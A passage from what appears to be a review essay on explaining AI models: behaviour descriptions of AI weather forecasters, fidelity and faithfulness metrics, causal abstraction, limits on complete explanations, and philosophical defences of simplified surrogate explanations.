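Unlike the one-line rule, this explanation implies that a probabilistic model should handle extremes better, because it produces a range of separate forecasts and does not have to average them. Wessel and colleagues tested two such models on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based set. For the two AI models, the figure was between 9% and 21%, depending on the model and lead time. Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models underestimate record-breaking extremes. Wessel and colleagues object that such studies mostly tested models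 trained to predict an average, and compared them with single runs of a physics-based model.

For hurricanes, the prediction only partly holds. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the probabilistic model FGN located about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based set of forecasts. But it still made the strongest winds too weak, so averaging cannot be the whole cause. The training data may be another cause, because peak winds are also too low in the historical record these models first learned from. The models' wind speeds resemble that record, though Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this does not prove the cause. Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues (2026), in *TCBench*, also blame biased training data, and add that most of these models predict only the atmosphere, although storms draw their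 energy from the ocean.

A forecaster on shift can use the one-line rule without knowing the causes behind it. Those causes matter when ECMWF changes the model, because they suggest which changes would make the rule out of date.

### What forecasters want to know

The evidence on what forecasters themselves ask for is thin, but it mostly favours descriptions of behaviour. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) reports on sixteen online meetings with South Korea's National Institute of Meteorological Sciences and three advisory sessions with experts. The forecasters had three requests concerning a model that predicts rain a few hours ahead:

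- its systematic errors for each type of rainfall, to help them decide whether to use it at all;
- the early signs that a storm cell is about to grow, so that they could watch those places more closely;
- how reliable its predictions are locally.

Only the request for early signs requires more than the model's record of success and failure, and it is as much about storms as about the model.

Forecasters also check whether a forecast makes sense as weather. ECMWF's developers write in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) that good overall scores are not enough to build trust, because forecasters value physically plausible output and patterns they recognise. From September 2025, Germany's weather service had its forecasters compare its AI model with existing guidance in their daily work. *AICON* (2026) calls this kind of evaluation essential before full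 deployment.

The National Hurricane Center has followed a similar course. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes a period of testing in which forecasters learned the new models' strengths and weaknesses. Hogsett also says that because these systems change quickly, people must constantly understand why a model produced its result. Research on this is under way, Hogsett says, but the center already uses the models. This is one official's account, but it fits the weather example, in which the causes of an error matter most when the model changes.

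### Finding a rule and teaching it

Engineers produce a behaviour description by grouping the model's errors, looking for a property that the cases in a group share, stating that property in the user's terms, and then testing the resulting rule on new cases.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automated much of this. The method places each case in a mathematical space where similar cases lie close together. An algorithm searches that space for neighbourhoods in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each neighbourhood and refines the description over several rounds by contrasting cases.

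The test on new cases matters because a search through many groups will find some that look bad by luck. If a model is equally accurate on 100 groups and engineers flag any group that fails a test at the 5% level, they should expect about five false alarms. Allen and colleagues guarded against this kind of mistake by keeping the 2025 storms out of the training data.

A rule can also pass the test but be useless if users cannot tell when it applies. "AIFS is worst during rapid intensification" is true, but a forecaster learns that a storm has intensified rapidly only afterwards. "AIFS is 40 knots too low on average in the North Atlantic" is less precise about the cause, but the forecaster always knows which ocean the storm is in. To help forecasters in advance, the rule about rapid intensification would need to refer to warning signs, such as a warm ocean and little change in wind with height.

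Cabrera and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* that a description should above all be *actionable*, meaning that it helps people decide whether to rely on the AI and what to do instead if the AI is wrong. It should also be *simple* enough to remember and *significant*, covering only behaviours that are common or have serious consequences. They tested such descriptions with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions could make people working with the AI more accurate, because they noticed more of its failures and relied on it more where it was more accurate than they were.

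Mozannar and colleagues taught their rules in a training session, or onboarding, before people began work. Onboarding improved accuracy by about 5% in detecting traffic lights in blurry images, but helped less with answering questions. People who were shown advice about when to rely on the AI, without training, did worse than those with no advice. Showing users a correct rule may therefore not be enough, and they may need practice with examples to learn where it applies.

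### Tested reliability in place of explanation

Some philosophers defend a stronger claim, that a good enough record makes an explanation of the model unnecessary. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed the argument for computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow. In their view, called computational reliabilism, people are right to trust a result if a reliable process produced it. They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

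- verification and validation, which check that the program does what its designers intended and that its results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the assumptions;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning, holding that an output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, even if no one can show how it works. Advocates of transparency instead look for the justification inside the algorithm.

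It is hard to specify what an algorithm is reliable at, which philosophers call the generality problem. AIFS is reliable for hurricane tracks and unreliable for hurricane winds, so "AIFS is reliable" is neither true nor false until someone names the task. The pneumonia model had a good record at predicting survival with hospital care, but the decision to send a patient home depended on survival without it. Reliabilism therefore needs behaviour descriptions, because a claim of reliability depends on an accurate description of the cases it covers.

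*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* turns a similar idea into a proposal for institutions. It proposes replacing the black box with a "behavioral box", in which people judge a system by outputs they can observe and verify. Qualified domain experts would run standard tests, document how the system performs under controlled conditions and keep auditing it. Other users would rely on those experts, as patients take prescribed drugs without knowing the pharmacology. Developers would still study the model's internals, but nobody would present the results to users as reasons for a decision.

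The comparison with drugs is good, partly because drugs are approved for stated uses, with warnings about others. It is limited because models, unlike drugs, change after approval. A new version of AIFS could make both the wind table and the correction outdated, so experts would have to certify each version. According to the proposal itself, relying on experts could create bottlenecks, introduce a discipline's biases and let powerful interests capture the process.

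*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes what a certificate might contain. Regulators choose δ, the highest acceptable failure rate, and regulators and developers together choose ε, the range of input variation the system must tolerate. If the statistical assumptions don't hold across the whole range, the certifier can narrow it and mark the rest as uncertified.

Certifying a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 independent tests in a row without a failure. If a system's true failure rate is δ, the chance that it passes n such tests is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches roughly 3/δ. Extreme events are too rare to provide that many tests. In Allen and colleagues' comparison of forecasts for the North Atlantic and East Pacific, all the data on Category 5 hurricanes, the strongest class, came from two storms.

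### Conditions nobody has tested

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the cases the system will meet in use, and the main objection to relying on observed behaviour concerns this assumption. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that engineers have no meaningful way to measure how much of an AI system's relevant behaviour their tests have covered. Running more tests, or more varied ones, therefore does not increase confidence proportionately. For instance, a model that relies on a shortcut can pass every test in which the shortcut works.

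Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, conclude that certifiers need evidence about how a model decides as well as its outputs. Across several datasets and model types, they report failures that checks on predictions alone did not reveal.

On the other side, *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026) argues that people ask mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to solve a problem it was not meant for. It proposes authorising a system for a specific domain on the basis of independent checks and continued monitoring. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* adds that current mechanistic methods explain only part of a language model's behaviour. (Whether readings of a model's internal states can predict its behaviour is a question for a later section.)

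Weather models provide evidence for both sides. Scientists wrote the equations in ECMWF's physics-based model and can inspect every step, yet at least 39% of the heat records in 2022 were above its whole range of forecasts. Knowing the mechanism did not make the model reliable, and measuring the failure required a comparison with observations. Realistic behaviour also does not prove that a model's mechanism is realistic. FGN's storms show nearly the same relationship between strong winds and low pressure as the reference data, with a rank correlation of −0.83 against −0.88, although its training never directly rewarded that relationship. Chalumeau and colleagues say this similarity does not show that the model has learned the underlying physics.

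However, some facts about how a model works apply to cases nobody has tested. The weather model AIFS uses a grid of 28-kilometre cells, which cannot represent the core of a compact hurricane in any ocean or any future season. An engineer could have predicted from the grid alone that AIFS would forecast such storms poorly, though not that the error would be 40 knots in one ocean and 11 in another. The grid size is part of the model's design, so knowing it requires no analysis of the network's activations.

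A model can also succeed outside familiar conditions. In January 2025 AIFS predicted a record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast ten days ahead, earlier than the physics-based model, although its developers found no clear parallel in the training data. Forecasters can't tell from one success how the model will do on the next unprecedented storm. Those at the National Hurricane Center handle this uncertainty by comparing AI and physics-based models, because the two tend to make different errors. When the models disagree, that can be a reason for caution even if no existing rule covers the storm.

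## How is the faithfulness of an explanation measured, and what does simplifying cost?

Forecasters can check a description of a model's behaviour against the weather, but checking whether an explanation is faithful requires comparing it with the model. The result depends on whether the comparison covers only the model's outputs or also the steps that lead to them.

### Agreement with the model

Comparing outputs measures an explanation's fidelity. For a model h, a surrogate g and test cases x₁ to xₙ,

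fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = h(xᵢ)]

where the bracket counts as 1 when the two outputs agree and as 0 when they differ.

High overall fidelity can hide poor fidelity in the cases that matter most. Suppose a lender's model decides 1,000 loan applications, and the lender tells applicants that it approves anyone whose income is at least five times the yearly repayments. This rule matches the model's decision for 920 applicants, a fidelity of 92%. But 60 of the 80 disagreements are among the 100 borderline applicants, whose scores fell close to the model's cut-off, so the rule's fidelity for that group is only 40%.

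| Applicants | Number | Rule agrees with model | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| Borderline cases | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

People who narrowly miss a loan are probably the most likely to appeal, and in the borderline group the rule wrongly predicts the model's decision more than half the time. This can easily happen because, near the cut-off, even a small error in imitating the score can reverse the predicted decision. The lender should therefore report fidelity separately for the people who will rely on the explanation.

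Fidelity is also inflated when the model makes the same decision in most cases. If the model approved 900 of the 1,000 applicants, the uninformative explanation "it approves everyone" would have a fidelity of 90%.

Fidelity measures how often an explanation agrees with the model, whether or not the model is right. When the rule and the model disagree about whether someone will repay, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the rule were right about 50 of the 80 disputed applicants and the model about the other 30. The rule would then be more accurate than the model by two percentage points. It might be a better way to lend, but it would still be a false account of how the model decided those 80 cases.

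A feature attribution makes no predictions, so researchers test it by altering the model's input. Deleting the features with the highest attribution scores should change the output a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those features should change it little (sufficiency). But deleting an applicant's income creates a case unlike any in the training data, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work showing that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can both rise with no change in the model's predictions or the explanations.

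### How LIME trades accuracy for simplicity

Most explanation methods give up some faithfulness to stay readable, and LIME does so with an explicit formula. To explain one case, it generates variations of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple surrogate to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, defines the best explanation of a case x as the surrogate that minimises a sum of two quantities:

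ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(h, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

G is the set of surrogates a person could read, such as short linear formulas or small decision trees. L measures how badly g imitates the model h, and πₓ gives more weight to variations close to x. Ω measures complexity, such as tree depth or the number of features in a formula.

Suppose the best surrogate with two features has a local error of 0.10, the best with five has 0.06, and the best with twenty has 0.05. If each feature adds a penalty of 0.01, the totals are 0.12, 0.11 and 0.25, so LIME selects the surrogate with five features. If each feature adds 0.02, the totals are 0.14, 0.16 and 0.45, so it selects the one with two. The model being explained is the same in both cases, and the selection changes only because the designer judged differently how much a reader can take in and set the penalty accordingly.

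*How can we trust opaque systems?* describes the general problem in the same way, using a weighted sum of an explanation's size and its discrepancy from the model. The right weights depend on what the explanation is for.

However, a surrogate with a low total can still be wrong about what the user wants to know. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) objected that LIME does not measure the fidelity of the surrogate's coefficients, or even ensure that the surrogate classifies the explained case correctly. If the surrogate approves an applicant whom the model refused, the applicant cannot use it to find out how much more income would have been enough.

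Usually, the correct explanation is also not known in advance, so there is nothing to check a method's explanation against. *How can we trust opaque systems?* proposes consistency as a partial substitute. Each method should first give consistent explanations in closely related applications. If several methods pass this test, agreement among them counts as evidence. The order matters because unreliable methods can all agree on a wrong explanation.

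### Soundness and completeness

A short explanation can be unfaithful because it contains something false or because it leaves something out, and an overall fidelity score does not distinguish the two. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguished them with two terms borrowed from logic. *Soundness* is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and *completeness* is the extent to which the explanation covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). Replacing a sum of weighted features with a few rules reduces soundness, while showing only some of the data behind a recommendation reduces completeness.

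They varied both in an experiment with 17 people without a background in computer science. Each participant named five artists. A music recommender then found the 15 most similar people among about 200,000 users of the website Last.fm and used their listening to choose 20 artists. A set of 100 decision trees, trained separately for each participant, picked up to eight songs by those artists. Participants listened to the songs with explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it.

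| Group | Explanation of why the system chose the song | Rest of the system |
|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | A sample of the 100 real trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty and an overview of the process |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One tree fitted to imitate the 100 | 10 similar listeners and the system's certainty |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the 100 real trees | 5 similar listeners |
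| Low soundness, high completeness | A tree with a single feature, such as tempo | All 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty and an overview of the process |

The researchers scored each person's mental model, or understanding of how the recommender worked, by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. People who received the fullest explanations had three of the top four scores, and only people in that group correctly described how the system selected songs. Most of those who received medium explanations scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best.

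Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness for understanding. People also felt that more complete explanations were worth the effort of reading. They found very unsound explanations more mentally demanding, even though these were simpler, and lost trust in them. The researchers compared the single-feature tree to the explanations of commercial recommenders, such as one that justifies recommending a film by its genre.

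The study had only 17 people in four groups, so it is weak evidence for ranking the two qualities. The scoring also favours complete explanations, because people who have read more about a system can make more true statements about it. This bias is less likely to explain the finding about very unsound explanations, because those participants received as much information about the rest of the system as the most successful group.

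The participants also had paper and a researcher asking questions, so they had a reason to read. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a user study of explanations that point to a model's training data, found that presentation affects whether detail helps. People who got all the detail at once did not consistently criticise the material better than people who got a summary. When people could open the detail step by step, they processed much more of it, with about the same mental load as those who read summaries. Users preferred summaries because they felt comfortable, but comfort is a poor guide to whether a summary contains enough information.

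### Matching outputs and matching steps

A surrogate can match all of a model's outputs and still work differently, so *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful if its steps also match the model's, so that the activations it predicts at each layer are close to the real ones.

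A pocket calculator and a child with a times table both answer 56 when asked for 7 × 8, so an explanation of how either one works would predict the other's answer. But the child's table stops at 12, so the difference in method matters for 13 × 14, which the calculator can still answer. A loan applicant who only wants to know whether a higher income would change the decision may just need an explanation that predicts the model's outputs correctly. An engineer who needs to know what the model will do with unfamiliar cases has reason to ask about the steps it follows.

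Every neural network has an explanation that matches its steps perfectly, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the *straightforward explanation*. It traces every operation the network performs on one input and amounts to a formal proof that this input produces this output. Like the printout of every weight and activation, it is faithful but useless to a reader, so a good explanation must do more than match the steps.

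A complete mechanistic explanation of a language model would be too long for most people to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026) calculate in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that a person reading day and night could take in about 4 billion bits of text a year. A language model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, stores about 16 billion bits, so reading the parameters once would take four years. A mechanistic explanation that people can use must therefore leave out or merge most of the steps in the network's computation, and researchers need a way to test whether what remains is true of the network.

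### Testing an account by swapping values

Causal abstraction is the main framework for testing whether a mechanistic explanation is faithful to the model. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm, states which neurons hold each of its intermediate results, and checks whether changing those neurons has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One researcher proposes that it adds x and y first, holds the subtotal in a certain group of neurons, and then adds z. Another thinks that the same neurons hold y + z. Both accounts give the correct sum for every input, so their fidelity is identical. A swap can separate them:

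1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 7, and record the activations of the group. They should represent 9 if the group holds x + y, or 12 if it holds y + z.
2. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, which would normally give 6, but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones.
3. Read the output. If the group holds x + y, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds y + z, the output should be 1 + 12 = 13. If the network makes no use of the group, the output should still be 6.

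One swap is not enough, because different accounts can predict the same result by coincidence. If the first input had been 4, 5 and 6, both researchers would have predicted 12. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is therefore based on many swaps. It is the share in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. A score of 1 means the output matched in every tested swap.

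The intermediate results can be concepts as well as numbers. In principle, a researcher could test whether a group of neurons in the pneumonia network represents "chronic lung disease" by swapping the group's activations between patients.

### Many mechanisms for one network

Even perfect scores may not identify a single mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list a very large number of candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, outputting 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the first is 0 and the second is 1.

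The team used both common search methods. The first starts from the network. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly after they removed everything else. They then found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps consistent with its activations, or about 45,500 interpretations in all. The second method starts from candidate algorithms. The team took two and used the swapping test to look for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 places with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

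As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations but did not reduce it to one. The reduction was presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

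These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not appear in large language models, though they think anyone who believes it won't should show why. A second paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes an already published conflict of this kind, in which two research groups studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid mechanistic explanations that contradict each other.

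Choosing the simplest account does not solve the problem, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Stricter tests may help more. Circuit tests check whether the chosen part can do the job alone, and Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic, holding that a network has a unique underlying explanation. They argue that an account is probably close to it if it correctly predicts the activations at every layer and still holds under interventions, since such success would otherwise be a miracle. The XOR results weaken this argument for any less demanding test, because thousands of incompatible accounts succeeded in those experiments.

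Whether it matters to users that a model has several explanations depends on what they use them for. Classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and engineers use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations may be harmless if each one lets people predict or control the network. But circuits that agree on the test data can behave differently on other inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports that circuits submitted as evidence about a model do not hold up under reasonable changes in the analysis, and that its competing circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Two equally competent analysts could therefore give an auditor different accounts of the same model.

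There is also no agreed way to decide between the analysts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, lists the lack of accepted measures for the faithfulness, completeness and usefulness of mechanistic explanations among the field's main problems. According to a survey cited in *Explanation Multiplicity*, existing faithfulness scores for circuits are so sensitive to apparently minor choices that they partly reflect the researcher's method. Mechanistic explanations of neural networks are thus also approximations, and calling an explanation "mechanistic" does not show that it is more faithful than a well-tested surrogate.

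### A proof that perfect explanations have limits

Better methods might reduce these errors, but Suzuki and Wang prove that they cannot always eliminate them. Earlier impossibility results concerned particular methods, such as feature attribution. Theirs covers any explanation in writing, and it states that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The AI works in a complex environment.
- It performs well.
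- Its explanation is interpretable.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

The proof depends on how Suzuki and Wang define these conditions. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate Q(y|x), the probability that the AI gives output y for input x, to any desired precision. Performance is good if the AI gives high probability to the correct output, which makes −log Q(y|x) small. They leave interpretability undefined, assuming only that an interpretable explanation must be short because people can read and remember a limited amount. They measure complexity by the Kolmogorov complexity C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output y from the input x.

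If eₓ is a completely faithful explanation of how the AI responds to x, then

−log Q(y|x) + L|eₓ| + 2 log(L|eₓ| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here |eₓ| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits needed to store a character, and c is a constant that does not depend on the AI, the input or the output. The same inequality holds for averages over all the cases in the environment. If the right side is large and the AI performs well, the explanation has to be long.

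The proof uses the explanation to compress the correct answer, y. Since the explanation is completely faithful, a computer can use it to work out the probability of every possible answer. A standard coding method then gives likelier answers shorter codes, so the code for y is at most about −log Q(y|x) bits long. A fixed program can reconstruct y from the explanation and this code. Together they amount to a program that produces y from x, and by definition no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). The logarithmic term covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends, and the constant covers the fixed program.

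For example, suppose the shortest program for a correct answer is 8,000 bits and the AI predicts the answer well enough to encode it in 1,000 bits. If we ignore the small terms, a completely faithful explanation needs at least 7,000 bits, or 1,000 characters of plain English text at seven bits each. A better AI would encode the answer in fewer bits, so the minimum length would rise.

That is less than a page, and the example points to a weakness in the result. C(y|x) can hardly exceed the length of the answer, because a program can always produce an answer by containing it. So the minimum explanation length set by the inequality is at most about a page for a chatbot's one-page reply, and zero for a loan decision, where the output is "yes" or "no". The true minimum could be far higher, but the theorem does not establish that. Suzuki and Wang's conclusion that most applications must give up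 complete faithfulness therefore rests more on the size of today's models than on the inequality.

For the theorem to require more than a trivial explanation, the correct answers must also be hard to compress while the AI still predicts them well. If the answers were random coin tosses, C(y|x) would be large, but the AI would predict them badly, so −log Q(y|x) would be large too and the inequality could hold with almost no explanation. Suzuki and Wang prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large, but their example is an artificial task with a single fixed answer that has no short program. They concede that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment such as human language. As indirect evidence that it is high, they note that computers wrote text poorly until language models became very large.

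The theorem applies only to complete faithfulness. It sets no limit on how short an explanation can be if it matches the model in 99% of cases, or if it correctly reports the main reason for one decision and says nothing about the rest. Suzuki and Wang leave the limits on such partial explanations to future work, and recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. (Whether an explanation may also include statements known to be false is a separate dispute, which the next section takes up.)

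They also allow for replacing the model with its surrogate, which usually lowers performance. The lender in the earlier example could let the income rule make the decisions, and the rule would then be a completely faithful explanation of them, including in the borderline cases. The effect on performance has to be measured. With the invented figures above, the rule was more accurate than the model.

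## Can a simplified or partly false explanation still give understanding?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would have a lender replace an opaque model with a readable rule that makes the decisions. Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs* that Rudin argued in 2019 against using black-box models at all where the stakes are high, because explanations produced for them afterwards "must be wrong". Several philosophers accept that such explanations are partly false but deny that this makes them useless.

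### The rationalisation objection

If a surrogate matched its model on every case, it would be just as accurate and easier to read, and nobody would need the model. Any surrogate that people use alongside a model therefore differs from it somewhere. Critics conclude that the surrogate offers a rationalisation, meaning a plausible story that need not contain the actual grounds of the decision. The argument has three premises:

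1. The surrogate computes something different from the model.
2. Its output sometimes differs from the model's.
3. An explanation with both of these defects gives little real understanding of the model.

The lender's income rule from the previous section fits the first two premises. It only compares income with repayments, and it mispredicts the model's decision for 80 of 1,000 applicants. "Must be wrong" here means wrong in some cases, since the rule predicts the other 920 decisions correctly. Even for some of those, it may give income as the reason when the model refused the loan for another reason. The three replies below accept the first two premises and dispute the third.

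### Judging machines by their reasons

Zerilli (2020), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, starts from how people explain their own decisions. A judge who passes a lenient sentence might say that the offender seemed remorseful and that the aim was rehabilitation. These reasons describe what the judge believed and wanted, not the workings of the judge's brain, which no one could follow anyway. We still treat such reasons as enough to assess the sentence. Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more of a machine that takes over the job and is about as opaque as a brain.

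The argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three "stances" a person can take in predicting what something will do:

- The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and the thing's material make-up. It works for everything, but for a chess computer it would mean calculating the flow of electrons.
- The *design stance* uses knowledge of what the parts do, as when someone consults a diagram of a chainsaw.
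- The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and aims. A chess computer "wants" to win and "knows" the rules and the position, so it will probably play one of the best few moves.

The intentional stance is the least exact of these and takes by far the least effort. Mechanistic explanations of AI models belong to the design stance.

Zerilli claims that attributing beliefs to a model can make its behaviour easier to predict, not that the model literally has them. For a network that scores prisoners for parole, these "beliefs" would include the facts about a prisoner and the generalisations the network learned in training, for instance that people over 21 whose offence is rated above 8 out of 10 are high-risk. Anyone who knew this rule, and knew that the tool's purpose was to score risk, could predict a low score for a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose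 offence is rated 7. Real tools can be nearly this simple. Zerilli cites a finding that a person's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the scores of one American tool with 137 variables.

On this view, an explanation is often good enough for judging a decision if it is brief and matches the system's behaviour well enough for people to predict outputs much better than chance, including for new inputs. Stating the system's beliefs and aims makes such brevity possible. Prediction matters because a reason explains a decision only if it actually led to that decision, and a reason that did so should lead to the same decision again. In a well-known demonstration of LIME, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "There is snow in the picture, and snow indicates a wolf" is short, and it gives a reader enough to predict what the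 classifier will do and to reject its reasoning.

The second condition is weaker than it looks, as one of Zerilli's own examples shows. In it, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in most datasets, but does not use race as an input. Zerilli says an explanation that cites race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. A prisoner who relied on it would complain that the tool considers race, and the prison could truthfully answer that it does not. The better complaint is that criminal history stands in for race, but the prisoner could not work that out from the explanation's predictive success alone. Zerilli also asks only that these explanations predict as well as the ones human officials give, while admitting that it may be impossible to measure how well the officials' explanations predict.

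Zerilli accepts that some decisions need a deeper explanation. One case is when a short explanation predicts badly. Another is when a system is so simple that it hardly makes "decisions" in the human sense, and people can reasonably expect to see its full workings. A third is when the reason is clear but baffling. "Asthma lowers the risk" is brief and describes the pneumonia model well, but a doctor cannot judge it without knowing about intensive care. Sometimes no such background is known, and even a detailed account of the system leaves the correlation unexplained. Zerilli adds that it would be rash to dismiss the system's finding for that reason alone.

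### Surrogates as idealised models

The philosopher Will Fleisher, whose argument Sullivan examines, defends surrogates by comparing them with scientific models. Scientists often explain complicated things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. It falsely treats the molecules as if they never interacted, but it still helps a student understand why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure inside. LIME represents a complex model as a simple weighted sum. Fleisher thinks this deliberate falsehood can also help people understand, because it makes the explanation short enough to grasp and marks features as unimportant by setting their influence to zero.

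Fleisher also points out that a false model can isolate one causal pattern among many. To explain why vampire bats share food with unlucky neighbours, biologists use a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to help each other. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how bats evolve, but leaving them out makes it easier to see the long-term benefit of returning favours. LIME simplifies in a similar way by covering only small changes to a case. A very large change in an applicant's debts might also reverse a refusal, but the applicant is more likely to manage a small change in income.

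This reply shows only that a false explanation can in principle give understanding. Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP can rank different features as most important for the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare so far. Physicists know from experiment roughly where the gas law becomes inaccurate, whereas a lender may not know this about a surrogate.

Andrés Páez reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of understanding. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), he challenges the view, held by many philosophers, that you cannot understand why something happened if your explanation is false. Someone who blames vandals for a house fire that faulty wiring caused does not understand the fire. But an engineer can use Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed, and it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse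 just because Newton's theory is strictly false.

The two examples differ in how much the error matters. For parts moving at 30 metres a second, Newton's figure for their energy differs from the relativistic one by less than one part in a hundred trillion, while the story about vandals is wrong about the cause. A surrogate could contain either kind of error, so Páez requires surrogates to be as faithful as possible, with their limits fully disclosed.

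Páez also disagrees with Zerilli about the value of tracking a model's behaviour. Páez argues that people who know only which inputs go with which outputs are trusting the model like an oracle, and that the pattern may break when the data change. Páez thinks people need some grasp of how the model works as a whole before an explanation of a single decision can help them. The point about changing data seems to count against surrogate models too, because a decision tree fitted to a model's past outputs can fail on new data just as easily.

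Páez's later paper, *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, rejects the comparison between surrogate models and idealisations that strip a phenomenon down to its true causes. Such an idealisation has one correct set of causes, because each factor either made a difference or did not. But several simple surrogates can imitate the same model equally well while using different features. Páez therefore values surrogates for what they help people do, above all correctly predict what the model would do if the inputs were different.

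Researchers can test that ability. Páez describes an experiment with a model that classified patients by their risk of type 2 diabetes. The researchers extracted a small decision tree from the model, and people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. The tree was less accurate than the model, which Páez accepts for some purposes. How much accuracy a user can give up depends on what the simpler model gets wrong, and a theory of understanding based on successful use does not specify the acceptable loss in advance.

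### Sullivan's test

Sullivan agrees that a partly false explanation can give understanding and asks which falsehoods are acceptable. The proposed test, from the philosopher Michael Strevens, is that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome.

The ideal gas law passes in ordinary conditions. Physicists can write a more exact equation by adding terms for the interactions between molecules:

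PV / (nRT) = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

With only the 1 on the right-hand side, the equation is the ideal gas law. B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. For nitrogen at 0 °C, B is about −10 cubic centimetres per mole. One mole fills about 22,400 cubic centimetres at atmospheric pressure, so the first correction is less than 0.05%. Compressing the gas to a hundredth of that volume increases this correction to about 4.5%, and the later terms matter as well. Ignoring the interactions between molecules is harmless at low pressure, and we learn from doing so that they hardly matter there.

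Sullivan contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. Suppose, using invented figures, that roads and farms each deposited 100 units and that 40 of the road units landed more than 5 km away. The model would count 60 units from roads and 100 from farms, and would attribute 62.5% of the pollution to farms instead of 50%. People wanted to know how to divide the blame, and the assumption distorted the answer. The modellers later removed it.

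Applying the test to an AI model requires a definite rule. Sullivan considers two, given here with h for the model and g for the surrogate:

- *Mapping:* g(x) = h(x) for every input x.
- *Elimination:* h(x without Y) = h(x), for every set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

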